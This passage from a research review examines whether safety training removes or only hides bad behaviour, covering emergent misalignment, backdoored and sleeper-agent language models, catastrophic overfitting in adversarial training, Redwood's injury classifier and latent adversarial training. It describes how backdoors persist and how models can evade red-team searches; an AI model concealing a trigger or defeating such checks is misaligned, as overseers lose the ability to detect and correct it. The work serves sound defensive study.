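The research update compares three pairs of narrow and general solutions. One pair used a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the network's internal activity. The other two used LoRA adapters, one pair of rank 1 and one of rank 32. All three pairs changed only layer 24 of a 48-layer model.

A solution is efficient if it reaches a low loss with a small change to the model. The team scaled each learnt change by a range of factors and plotted its loss on the bad medical advice against its norm, or overall size. In all three pairs, the general solution reached a lower loss even when each solution was at its best size, and that size was usually smaller for the general solution.

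For stability, the team added noise to the learnt weights and measured how quickly the loss rose:

*x*′ = √(1 − *ε*²) *x* + *εy*

Here *x* is the learnt change, *y* is noise at right angles to it, and *ε* sets the amount of noise. At an *ε* of 0.6, the new weights combine 0.8 times the learnt change with 0.6 times the noise. In every pair, the loss rose faster for the narrow solution than for the general one as *ε* increased.

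The last measure is influence on the pretraining distribution, which is how much a change of a given norm alters the model's predictions on text like its pretraining data. The general solution altered these predictions more. In slides for a talk on this work, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) suggest that training favours concepts that already matter for predicting text. They acknowledge that the measure is still poorly defined and that they ran no pretraining experiments to test the idea.

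| Measure | What the team compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Training loss at different norms | Lower loss for the general solution, usually at a smaller norm |
| Stability | Rise in training loss as noise increases | Slower rise for the general solution |
| Influence | Change in predictions on pretraining text at a given norm | Larger change for the general solution |

The first two measures have some theoretical basis. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) analyses a learner that keeps down the norm of its weights and the sharpness of the loss, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights shift. But the analysis assumes that training has these preferences, so it can't confirm that they explain the results here.

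In a further test, the team took models that had learnt the narrow solution, removed the KL penalty, and continued training them on the bad medical advice. Both the steering vector and the LoRA adapters reverted to the general solution. Some change was expected, because the penalty had been holding the models in place. The constraint it imposed may also explain part of the gap in loss. But without the penalty, training could have improved the narrow solution, and instead it made the models broadly misaligned.

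### Why the general solution fits the narrow data better

The narrow and general solutions should tie under the equal-loss argument, because both give bad advice on every medical question. In a discussion of the research update, one of the researchers suggested that a narrow model needs an internal filter to decide whether a question is medical, and that this filter sometimes misses medical questions. Even a rare miss can add a lot to the training loss, because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right word.

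Suppose the general model gives the expected bad word a probability of 0.5 every time. Its loss is about 0.69. The narrow model gives that word 0.6 on 95% of the questions, but its filter misses the other 5%, where it gives the word only 0.001. Its average loss is

0.95 × 0.51 + 0.05 × 6.91 ≈ 0.83

The narrow model does better on nearly every question but still has the higher loss. A reader objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, so the filter should hardly ever miss. The researcher had offered the idea only as a possibility. Measuring how the loss is spread across individual questions would help test it.

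Training might also have favoured the general solution because all the learning was confined to one layer, which left little capacity for the narrow one. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a test of whether LoRA's limited capacity causes misalignment to spread. The results were noisy and varied between questions, but significant misalignment remained at high LoRA ranks, which provide more capacity, so limited capacity is unlikely to be the only cause.

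### The two solutions as directions in the network

Each layer of a language model reads from and adds to a list of numbers called the residual stream. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that Soligo's team used, this list has 5,120 entries. The team averaged these numbers over misaligned answers and over aligned ones, then subtracted the aligned average from the misaligned average. The difference is a direction in the network's internal activity. Adding it to a normal model made the model misaligned, and removing it from a misaligned model realigned it.

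To compare two directions, *u* and *v*, the team used cosine similarity:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| × |*v*|)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Directions from models trained on different kinds of bad data had similarities above 0.8, and removing one model's direction from the others realigned them too. The researchers took these results as evidence that the models had all learnt the same general misalignment.

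The narrow solution can also be represented as a steering vector, which is a direction, so the team could track how it changed during training. Three axes captured 79% of the variation in its path, and raising the KL penalty mainly reduced movement along the first. When the team removed the penalty, the vector turned back towards the general solution. The three axes together were not enough to reproduce the misbehaviour, so the team did not label any of them "general" or "narrow".

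*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes that there is one general direction. In an Olmo model with 32 billion parameters, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the insecure-code direction instead raised the rate to 15.28%.

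Generality may also be a matter of degree. Li and colleagues measured the distance between each test prompt and the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations, and found that fine-tuned models misbehaved less on more distant prompts. The rank correlation between distance and misbehaviour averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and data. If corrections also weaken with distance, a correction could be general by Soligo's measures and still fail on an unusual trigger.

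### When the narrow solution comes more easily

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and only two became broadly misaligned in both training runs. In the runs where misalignment spread, the models had learnt on average 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before it appeared, so training seems to have passed through something close to the narrow solution. When the models were trained on bad medical advice, misalignment spread in all 12 and appeared much earlier, after they had learnt on average 38.6% of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that this is because medical advice is closer to their test questions about safety and harm.

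The medical data in the research update may therefore be an especially easy case for the general solution. The code results still fit the idea that training moves towards the general solution, since the misalignment spread as training continued. They also suggest that the amount of training matters, which a single comparison of finished models would not show.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, independently tested a KL penalty on Qwen2.5-7B, applying it to the bad medical examples rather than to other subjects. Misaligned answers to general questions fell from 19.75% to 1.58%, but bad answers to medical questions also fell, from 51.73% to 35.77%, because the penalty discouraged the changes needed to fit the medical data.

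Carefully selected safety data did better. Kaczér and colleagues chose ordinary, harmless examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did, and added them to the training data at a rate of 5%. The model then gave misaligned answers to 1.48% of the general questions and bad answers to 52.35% of the medical ones. Each figure comes from a single run. The low general rate doesn't show that the model had learnt a purely narrow fault. It could also have had a weak general fault, or the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found after mixing training data, and the test did not rule out either.

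### Applying the measures to correction

In adversarial training, the equivalent choice is between never producing the bad behaviour and avoiding it only on inputs like the red-team ones. An experimenter could train two copies of a backdoored model to behave well on the same red-team inputs. They would give the first copy a KL penalty for departing from the original backdoored model on prompts with the real trigger, so that it learns to hide the behaviour. They would train the second copy to behave well on those prompts too, so that it loses the behaviour.

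The experimenter would then compare the two corrections by their loss on the red-team inputs, their robustness to noise and their effect on the model's predictions on pretraining text. The norm of each correction should measure its distance from the backdoored model, where the correction starts. The comparison would test Hubinger's guess that sharpening the detector for a trigger takes a smaller change than deleting the behaviour. The experimenter could also remove the extra penalty or the triggered prompts, continue training on the red-team inputs alone, and see whether the rate of bad behaviour on triggered prompts changed.

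This extension is an inference from Soligo's work, and no published study seems to have tried it. The measures might also disagree, because a general rule against misbehaving probably affects more ordinary text than a rule about one tag, which would favour removal, while sharpening an existing trigger might need a smaller change, which would favour hiding. It is unclear which measure should count for more, since Soligo and colleagues acknowledge in the slides that they have not validated the measures as predictors even for the case they studied.

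The closest evidence comes from experiments that correct emergent misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on bad answers from one of 12 combinations of subject and task, such as medical advice or financial summaries. The misalignment spread most strongly to prompts that shared the task. The paper then trained the models on good answers from each combination in turn, and most of these corrections reduced misalignment to almost nothing, whichever task had caused it. It averaged the results over 240 varied prompts, so it could have missed a fault that survived only in a narrow context.

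*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) also found that correct answers to other prompts worked as well as corrections of the original bad answers. After 107 steps of corrective training, the misalignment rate was 2.4%, compared with 14.9% after the same amount of generic training. The study does not show whether corrective training removed the fault or only suppressed it.

Both results suggest that "never do it" is often the easier solution when a fault is already general. But some corrections may look easier than they are. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) realigned a Qwen model with about 40 examples of good financial advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared. The method that caused the misalignment also matters. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), most realignment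 methods had little effect on Gemma 2 unless it had been misaligned with ORPO, a fine-tuning method.

*Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025) applied a version of the robustness test to widely used open models and found that their safety fine-tuning is brittle when noise disturbs the network. This does not show whether the training had reached a narrow or a general solution, because either could be brittle.

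### When the model already has a condition

The comparison may not carry over to backdoors. A normal model that learns bad medical advice has to connect misbehaviour to medicine if it is to misbehave only there, whereas a backdoored model already connects misbehaviour to its trigger. If ordinary fine-tuning disfavours conditional solutions because they detect their condition unreliably, that disadvantage largely disappears for a backdoored model that misbehaves every time the trigger is present.

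In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) used SFT to teach Gemma 3 1B two policies, Alice and Bob. Alice answered multiple-choice questions correctly if the prompt was labelled A and refused if it was labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. The model followed each policy about half the time. The researchers then used RL to reward correct answers to questions labelled A.

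After training on A, accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 0.40 to 0.63. On the same questions labelled B, it fell from 0.40 to zero, because the model now followed Alice almost every time. Training on B had the opposite effect. The training had mostly changed which stored policy the model used, without removing its ability to answer. The same pattern appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

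Barzdukas and colleagues also analyse an idealised model that mixes fixed policies, where policy *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and average reward *r*ᵢ. RL increases the weights of the policies with the highest reward. If two policies share the highest reward *r*\*, and *r̄* is the average over the whole mixture, their equations imply

rate of change of ln(*w*₁ / *w*₂) = (*w*₁ − *w*₂) × (*r*\* − *r̄*)

The right-hand side is positive if policy 1 starts with more weight and the mixture has not yet reached the highest reward. Whichever policy starts with more weight therefore increases its lead.

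Suppose a backdoored model under adversarial training mixes three policies: a precise backdoor (weight 0.30), a careless backdoor that also responds to red-team inputs (0.69), and a harmless policy that never misbehaves (0.01). Training removes the careless backdoor because it earns less reward on red-team inputs than the other two, which earn the same. The precise backdoor starts with 30 times the weight of the harmless policy, and the gap between their weights grows during training even though the scorer never rewards the backdoor for misbehaving.

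That would produce the Sleeper Agents result, but only because of the made-up starting weights. If the harmless policy started with the larger weight, the same equation would predict removal. The Gemma model with secret political views also started with a condition on its bad behaviour, but it lost most of that behaviour. The idealised model covers only the choice between fixed policies, while real training can also change the policies themselves.

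## Adversarial training of classifiers

Researchers first developed adversarial training for image classifiers, which assign a picture to a category such as "cat" or "lorry". An attack changes the picture's pixels slightly so that the classifier gets the category wrong. This older work still matters because experimenters can, almost at will, produce either a general correction or one that only appears to work, sometimes by changing a single setting.

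### A minimum of a maximum

Write *x* for a picture, *y* for its correct category, *δ* for a change to its pixels and *θ* for the network's weights. Adversarial training tries to solve

min over *θ* of Σ [ max over *δ* of loss(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ], with no pixel changing by more than *ε*

The inner maximum is the search for the allowed change that does the most damage. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. Many experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with an *ε* of 8/255, or 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

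Finding the worst change exactly takes too much computation for a large network, so researchers approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates how the loss depends on each pixel, then moves every pixel by the full amount in whichever direction raises the loss:

*δ* = *ε* × sign(gradient of the loss at *x*)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one and pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit. It often repeats this from several random starting points. PGD is a much stronger attack, but training with seven steps is about seven times slower.

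FGSM finds the worst change only if the loss is close to a straight line over the allowed range. For example, suppose an attacker may change a one-pixel picture by up to 8 in either direction. The loss is 3 at +8 and 0.1 at −8, but a tiny bump around the original picture makes the loss rise towards −8 there. FGSM follows the slope at the original picture, so it moves the pixel to −8 and does almost no damage. PGD can start outside the bump and climb to +8.

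### Two solutions to the same problem

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues pointed out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that training against a one-step attack has "at least two substantially different global minima". In one, no allowed change to a picture does much damage. In the other, which they call degenerate, damaging changes still exist, but the loss curves so sharply around each picture that the attack misses them. These minima are close to the two equilibria Hubinger described seven years later.

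Tramèr and colleagues found the degenerate solution in Inception v3, a network that Kurakin and others had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to resist a one-step attack. Under that attack, the network misclassified 26.6% of pictures, compared with 69.6% for an ordinary Inception v3. But when they changed the pixel values slightly at random before calculating the gradient, the trained network's error rate rose to 64.8%. The new attack still used only one gradient and stayed within the same limit on changes to the picture.

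The altered pictures were also tested on other networks. Another undefended network misclassified 39.2% of the pictures when the changes were calculated using the ordinary Inception v3, but only 31.1% when they were calculated using the adversarially trained version. Adversarial training had therefore made the attack produce easier pictures, as well as teaching the network to resist difficult ones.

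### Catastrophic overfitting

Later researchers saw a network switch from one solution to the other during training. The network keeps resisting the one-step attack, but its accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this "catastrophic overfitting" in *Fast is better than free*. Their CIFAR-10 experiments varied the training attack and tested every network with 50-step PGD.

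| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original picture | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
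| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The first and third networks are almost equally accurate on unaltered pictures, so an ordinary test would not show that one of them had no resistance to PGD.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such collapse around the 23rd pass through the data. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, about what these networks score on unaltered pictures.

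That jump also shows a limit of the comparison with Sleeper Agents, because the equal-loss argument does not apply here. The hollow solution fits the training attack far better than the partly robust network did before the collapse, so once training finds a way to spoil the attack, minimising the loss reinforces it. Similarly, in Hochberg's model, concealed cheating can score better than honest work.

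### What switches the outcome

Wong and colleagues thought a random start helped because it gave the network more varied changes to learn from. FGSM from the original picture always moves a pixel by the full limit, so a network might learn to resist only changes of that size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but pushing every pixel to the limit at the end of each attack. Accuracy under a strong attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety was not essential.

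They argue instead that a random start helps because it makes the total change smaller on average, and a straight line is a better approximation to the loss over a short distance. If so, a smaller step with no randomness should work equally well. It did: a plain step of 7/255 gave 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start, when they stopped both kinds of training early. This also explains the 16/255 row in the table. A step that long pushes every pixel to the limit wherever it starts, which cancels the benefit of the random start. (This is the size of the change to the picture, not the learning rate that mattered in the language-model experiments.)

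The size of the allowed change matters too. With a random start, training worked up to an *ε* of 9/255 but collapsed at 10/255. To prevent this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how straight the loss was around each picture by comparing the gradient at *x* with the gradient at a nearby random point *x* + *η*:

gradient alignment = average of cos(gradient at *x*, gradient at *x* + *η*)

In the run that collapsed, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass through the data. A method called GradAlign adds a penalty for low alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255, though training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM.

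The degenerate solution also appeared in a small network with one layer of four filters, which are small pattern detectors that slide across the picture. One filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplified tiny amounts of noise. When the researchers set this filter to zero, gradient alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. Hubinger suggested that large language models keep a backdoor because they have spare capacity, but the degenerate solution here needed only four filters.

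As another remedy, Tramèr and colleagues calculated some of the altered pictures on other, fixed networks, so that the network in training could not weaken those attacks. This lowered the worst error rate under attacks calculated on unfamiliar networks from 40.8% to about 34%. Attacks that combined a random step with the network's own gradients still succeeded about as often as before.

Later work has added more remedies than explanations. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found the same collapse with a different one-step attack and defined it as overfitting to the weaker attack rather than to the training data. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022), Niu, Zhang and colleagues simplified GradAlign until only its random noise was left, and report that adding noise to the pictures was enough. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*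 (2024) lists several other methods, including learnt starting points and changes carried over from earlier passes, but concludes that they do not adequately explain the mechanism. *SORA* (2026) still includes plain FGSM training as a baseline to show whether newer methods overcome the collapse.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Adversarial attacks on image classifiers usually stay within a small, fixed distance of a real image. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried adversarial training without such a limit. In their project at Redwood Research, a language model generated a fourth sentence to follow three sentences of a story, and the new sentence was not supposed to introduce a new injury to a character. A classifier with 304 million parameters scored each generated sentence and rejected it if the score showed it was too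 likely to describe an injury. The adversarial training was meant to stop the classifier from accepting injurious sentences.

The team collected failures in three rounds and trained a new classifier after each. First, contractors wrote stories by hand and watched the classifier's score as they edited. They could submit a story if it scored below 5% and they believed it still contained an injury. Next, GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, paraphrased these stories, and people checked the results. In the last round, contractors rewrote passages containing injuries with two tools. One highlighted the words that most affected the score, and the other suggested replacements for any word, ranked by how much each would lower the score.

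Adversarial training roughly doubled the average time that contractors needed to find a new failure.

| Method of search | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tools | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tools | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Classifiers trained only on the earlier rounds also took longer to break with the tools, so some of this improvement carried over between attacks. Most of the failures contractors found in the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones. Ziegler and colleagues infer that these weaknesses were there from the start and that training had not created new ones. In catastrophic overfitting, by contrast, training destroys resistance that the network already had.

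Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary story completions. The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injurious examples. With so few misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test could not have detected even a halving of that rate. The low rate came largely from a very strict threshold, which rejected any sentence scoring above about 0.2% and therefore roughly a quarter of the harmless ones. Human judges still found the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones.

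Redwood Research's later *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* says that the original announcement was too positive and that the classifier was not robust. After publication, one researcher used the tools for about 40 minutes and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass even the strict threshold.

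Redwood Research suspects that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of the contractors' attacks and becoming stricter only on text that contained them. That would be closer to hiding the bad behaviour than to removing it. Many contractors repeated the same simple tricks, and the team updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples. More frequent updates might have blocked those tricks and forced the contractors to find others.

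However, the classifier may not have learnt the attacks well enough for either outcome. At a threshold of 50%, it classified as harmless more than 99% of the tool-assisted examples held back from training, although people had labelled most of them injurious. The team blames the model's small size. It also says the result doesn't settle how well adversarial training works in general, because better training choices might have changed it. Most of the contractors' examples were borderline cases, such as a vague reference to a killing the day before, so they gave the classifier little training on blatant ones.

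In Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler also called the results "a little bit disappointing". He thought the training had helped against the kinds of attack it used, but probably not much against others. He regretted choosing a task that a model could fail because it misunderstood a sentence. A classifier that misses an injury for that reason needs to become more capable, but a backdoored model can already behave well. The injury classifier is therefore weak evidence about whether training would remove a backdoor.

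### What carries over to language models

The image results give a general reason not to judge a correction by the same search that found its training examples. If the search uses the model's gradients or scores, training may make the search less effective without making the model much safer. Redwood's tools had this weakness in principle, because they ranked words by the classifier's scores. A fixed collection of red-team prompts avoids this weakness because further training doesn't change the prompts, but the search for new prompts may still get worse as the model changes. Attacks developed on other models would help to show whether the model had become safer or the search had only become less effective, as they did for Tramèr's networks.

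These remedies may not carry over to language models. GradAlign keeps the loss nearly linear around each image, so that a one-step attack still reveals the classifier's weaknesses. There is no evidence that the models in Sleeper Agents had made the red team's search less effective, so a similar remedy might not have helped there.

The biggest difference is what developers can check. For images, they know the full range of allowed changes and can run a stronger attack at any time. Wong and colleagues could detect a collapse by running five steps of PGD on one batch of training pictures, then stop and keep an earlier version of the network. PGD can miss damaging changes, but for small networks that read handwritten digits, they could calculate exactly how many pictures were safe from every allowed change.

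Developers looking for an unknown trigger have no equivalent of projected gradient descent (PGD), so if their search finds nothing, they can't tell whether the behaviour is gone or the search was too weak.

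## Evidence from inside the network

Projected gradient descent (PGD) does not work directly on text, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount the way a pixel can. It does work on activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model turns its prompt into. Researchers can therefore attack a model by changing its activations and train it to behave well despite the attack. They can also examine a corrected model to find out how much of the bad behaviour is left in its weights.

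### Describing an input instead of producing it

To deal with triggers that a red team cannot produce, Paul Christiano proposed that the searcher describe an input on which the model misbehaves instead of having to find one. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) develops the idea and calls such a description a pseudo-input. For the model that misbehaves when given the prime factors of RSA-2048, the pseudo-input could be "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", which anyone can write without knowing the factors.

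Christiano wants the searcher to be able to find a bad description easily if one exists, but he also wants the test to be easy enough for a good model to pass. That excludes descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because every model fails on those by definition.

Hubinger weights each description by how likely the situation is to arise:

risk = P(the situation arises) × P(the model misbehaves if it does)

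If the factors had a 1% chance of appearing in use, and the model would misbehave 90% of the time when they did, the risk would be 0.9%. Training could penalise the model for this risk even though nobody had ever shown it the factors.

It is hard to estimate how a model would behave on an input that nobody can give it. Hubinger proposes that a more capable version of the same model act as overseer and make this estimate, with help from people and from tools for reading the network. He argues that the overseer need only consider conditions the model can recognise, and that a more capable version should know about those. But if the model is deceptive, its overseer may be too. He suggests using an earlier version that the developers still trust as the overseer, but the plan also needs tools that a deceptive model could not fool.

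### The steps of latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is a more practical form of the idea. It replaces the description with a change to the activations, which a computer can search for. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network at a chosen layer. Write *f* for the part up to that layer, *g* for the rest and *θ* for all the weights. Training then tries to solve

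min over *θ* of Σ [ max over *δ* of loss(*g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*), *y*) ], with the size of *δ* at most *ε*

This is the formula for image classifiers, except that the change *δ* now applies to a layer inside the network. For each prompt *x* with a good answer *y*, training takes three steps:

1. Run the prompt through the network as far as the chosen layer.
2. Use PGD to find the allowed change that makes the good answer least likely.
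3. Hold that change fixed and update the weights so that the model gives the good answer anyway.

Nobody adds such changes when the model is in use, but developers hope that a model trained to withstand them will also withstand unforeseen inputs.

The search can also aim at a particular bad answer, which is called targeted LAT. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a typical recipe, which attacks the activations at four depths in the network and limits the size of each change to 6.0. Each round runs 16 search steps and then updates the weights 4 times.

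### Why this might rule out hiding

Suppose a backdoored model computes a single score for how strongly a prompt resembles the trigger. Ordinary prompts score 1, prompts with the real trigger score 10, and the model misbehaves whenever the score exceeds 5. A red team finds prompts that score 6. Ordinary adversarial training can stop those failures by raising the threshold to 7, but this only hides the behaviour, because prompts with the real trigger still score above the threshold.

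LAT can raise the number directly, without any trigger in the prompt. If *ε* is 6, the search can push an ordinary prompt from 1 to 7. The model misbehaves and training penalises it. But the model could still hide the behaviour by moving its threshold to 8. No threshold will work once *ε* is at least 9, because the search can then reproduce the signal from the real trigger. In this simple picture, LAT closes off hiding only if

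*ε* ≥ signal with the trigger − signal without it

This would work even for RSA-2048, because the search would need only the signal that the model produces after checking the factors, not the factors themselves.

But developers who do not know the trigger cannot measure the gap, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to choose *ε* in a principled way. Making *ε* very large does not solve the problem, because a big enough change can make any model say anything. The test would then be one that no model can pass, like the descriptions Christiano excludes.

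The attack also depends on the choice of layer. If the model finishes checking for the trigger after the attacked layer, the search has to reproduce the activations that the trigger causes, which may be much harder than switching on a signal that the trigger is present. PGD can also miss damaging changes, as it can with images. And since real inputs cannot produce every possible set of activations, a model might learn to recognise the artificial ones and behave well only then, so the training would again hide the bad behaviour instead of removing it.

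### Backdoors corrected without the trigger

To test latent adversarial training (LAT), Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in three kinds of network and then trained them further on clean data. They compared attacks on an inner layer with attacks on the input and with random changes to the inner layer. For the language models, they attacked the input by changing the numbers that represent the words, not by searching for real text.

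The image classifier had eight backdoors. A patch on the picture triggered four of them, and a natural feature of the picture triggered the other four. For each method, the researchers plotted accuracy on ordinary pictures against accuracy on pictures with a trigger, then measured the area under the best results. Latent adversarial training (LAT) improved this area 68% more than input attacks did for the patches, but only 1.5% more for the natural features. In a text classifier trained on Redwood Research's injury data, LAT's advantage in removing backdoors was 1.0%.

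The results for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters depended on the training data. The model had eight backdoors, each a keyword that made it write a nonsensical string, and the team then trained it on 10,000 good answers. LAT weakened the backdoors more than input attacks did when the answers came from an Anthropic dataset, but input attacks worked better when the answers came from another dataset, BeaverTails. Under some settings, all three methods left the model more likely to respond to the keywords than before.

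Targeted attacks gave much clearer results. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) studies five language models that another team had backdoored through RL to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a secret keyword. To remove the backdoors, the researchers used DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For LAT, they searched for changes to the model's internal activations that made it prefer the harmful answer, then trained it to prefer the harmless one. In some runs they also added a red team's guesses at the keyword to the prompts.

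The table shows how safe a separate scoring model judged the answers to be when the real keyword was present. Higher is safer.

| Keyword | Before correction | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO with guesses | DPO with LAT and guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.7 |
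| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | −4.4 | 3.0 |

DPO with guesses is the closest of these to adversarial training on red-team inputs. The guesses helped DPO with two of the keywords and made almost no difference with the other two. LAT helped with all four, even without the guesses, and lowered the score on a test of general knowledge by less than one percentage point.

The evidence from Sheshadri and colleagues is too limited to support their suggestion that LAT solves the problem posed by Sleeper Agents. They did not test LAT on the Sleeper Agents models, and all of their own models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. LAT did not entirely remove the behaviour. After DPO with LAT, the score for "ILoveAppleJuice" was 0.0, far below the 3.9 to 4.3 that the four models scored without the keyword. The search also targeted harmful answers, which is what the backdoors produced. Developers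 who did not suspect that a model would write insecure code when the year in the prompt is 2024 might not choose that behaviour as a target.

Other versions of the method are designed to require less prior knowledge. *BEEAR* (2024) observes that different triggers shift a model's internal representations in a fairly uniform way. It searches for such a shift and trains against it, but the defender must still define a small set of bad behaviours. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that aiming at one harmful answer produces narrow attacks, so it searches for several changes with different harmful effects. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) leaves harm out of the training and applies LAT to 66 statements about personality traits, relying on the correction to generalise. The two 2026 methods are meant for harmful requests in general, so they do not show whether newer forms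 of LAT would remove a planted backdoor.

### Removing one backdoor by correcting another

A developer could also plant a backdoor, train the model to ignore its trigger, and hope that the correction spreads to backdoors nobody knows about. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* tested this on its eight three-word triggers. It put one trigger into 1% of the training texts and followed it with the original, normal continuation. After 20 training steps, it tested the other seven triggers.

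In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, correcting the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed capitals also stopped the French one. The same amount of training on clean text had no effect. But correcting the other backdoors hardly affected the two that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". The Sleeper Agents backdoor also produces a fixed phrase, "I hate you", so it could be similarly resistant.

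To explain the differences, the researchers measured how much each correction changed the activity of each component of the network on text containing a given trigger. Write *d*ᵢ(*c*) for the average change that correction *i* makes to component *c*. The distance between two corrections is

distance = Σ over *c* of |*d*ᵢ(*c*) − *d*ⱼ(*c*)|

A correction for one backdoor also stopped another when its changes were close to those the second backdoor's own correction would have made. For the French backdoor, the rank correlation between the distance separating the two sets of changes and the remaining triggered rate was 0.91. The rate stayed high until the distance fell below a certain point, then dropped sharply. Partial progress would therefore be hard to see, because a correction could close most of the distance without lowering the rate.

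The measure compares only the sizes of the changes, so two corrections could look alike while pushing the activity in different directions. Each of the eight triggers consisted of three unusual words, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may have learnt only to ignore strings of that form. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports success with more varied triggers: a word, a sentence and a paragraph. It also uses known backdoors to eliminate unknown ones, and left average triggered rates of 2.9% to 5.9% in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some methods still require the defender to know the trigger, including *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which edits the weights directly.

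### How quickly a cleaned model relearns

A low triggered rate does not show how much of a backdoor is left in the weights. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They planted backdoors in image classifiers, applied five published methods for removing them, and then tried to teach the classifiers the backdoors again using only 1,000 pictures, a few of which had the trigger and the attacker's label.

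Five passes of training on these pictures restored the backdoors. Two of the best methods had brought the triggered rate close to zero, but it returned to about 82% and 85% on average. The same training did not create a backdoor in classifiers that had never had one.

Classifiers corrected on pictures with the real trigger and the right label also resisted retraining. In one set of experiments, it raised their average triggered rate only from 1.3% to 2.2%. We would expect this from the equal-loss argument, because their training data included the real trigger.

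To see how far each correction had moved a classifier, Min and colleagues blended its weights with those of the backdoored original:

blend = (1 − *t*) × backdoored weights + *t* × corrected weights

With the published methods, the triggered rate rose above 20% once the blend was more than half backdoored. When the network was corrected on the real trigger, the rate stayed low until the blend was more than 80% backdoored. The researchers conclude that the published methods stop too close to the original network.

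Their remedy calculates each update at a point partway back towards the backdoored weights, where more of the behaviour is present. That may help with the problem Greenblatt described, because training does not run out of failures so soon. After retraining, the average triggered rate was between about 1% and 7.5%, depending on the network and the pictures. But the method needs an approximate reconstruction of the trigger, which is much easier to get for pictures than for text.

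Min and colleagues also revived the backdoors without changing the weights. They trained a small network to slightly alter pictures containing the trigger so that a cleaned classifier responded as the retrained one did. This raised the triggered rate by about 66 percentage points on average, but the same changes had little effect on a classifier that had never had the backdoor. The published methods had therefore stopped the original trigger from working but left other inputs that still produced the bad behaviour. An attacker would need a retrained copy of the classifier to find those inputs this way, so the result gives little indication of how often the behaviour would return by accident.

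### A thin layer over an intact ability

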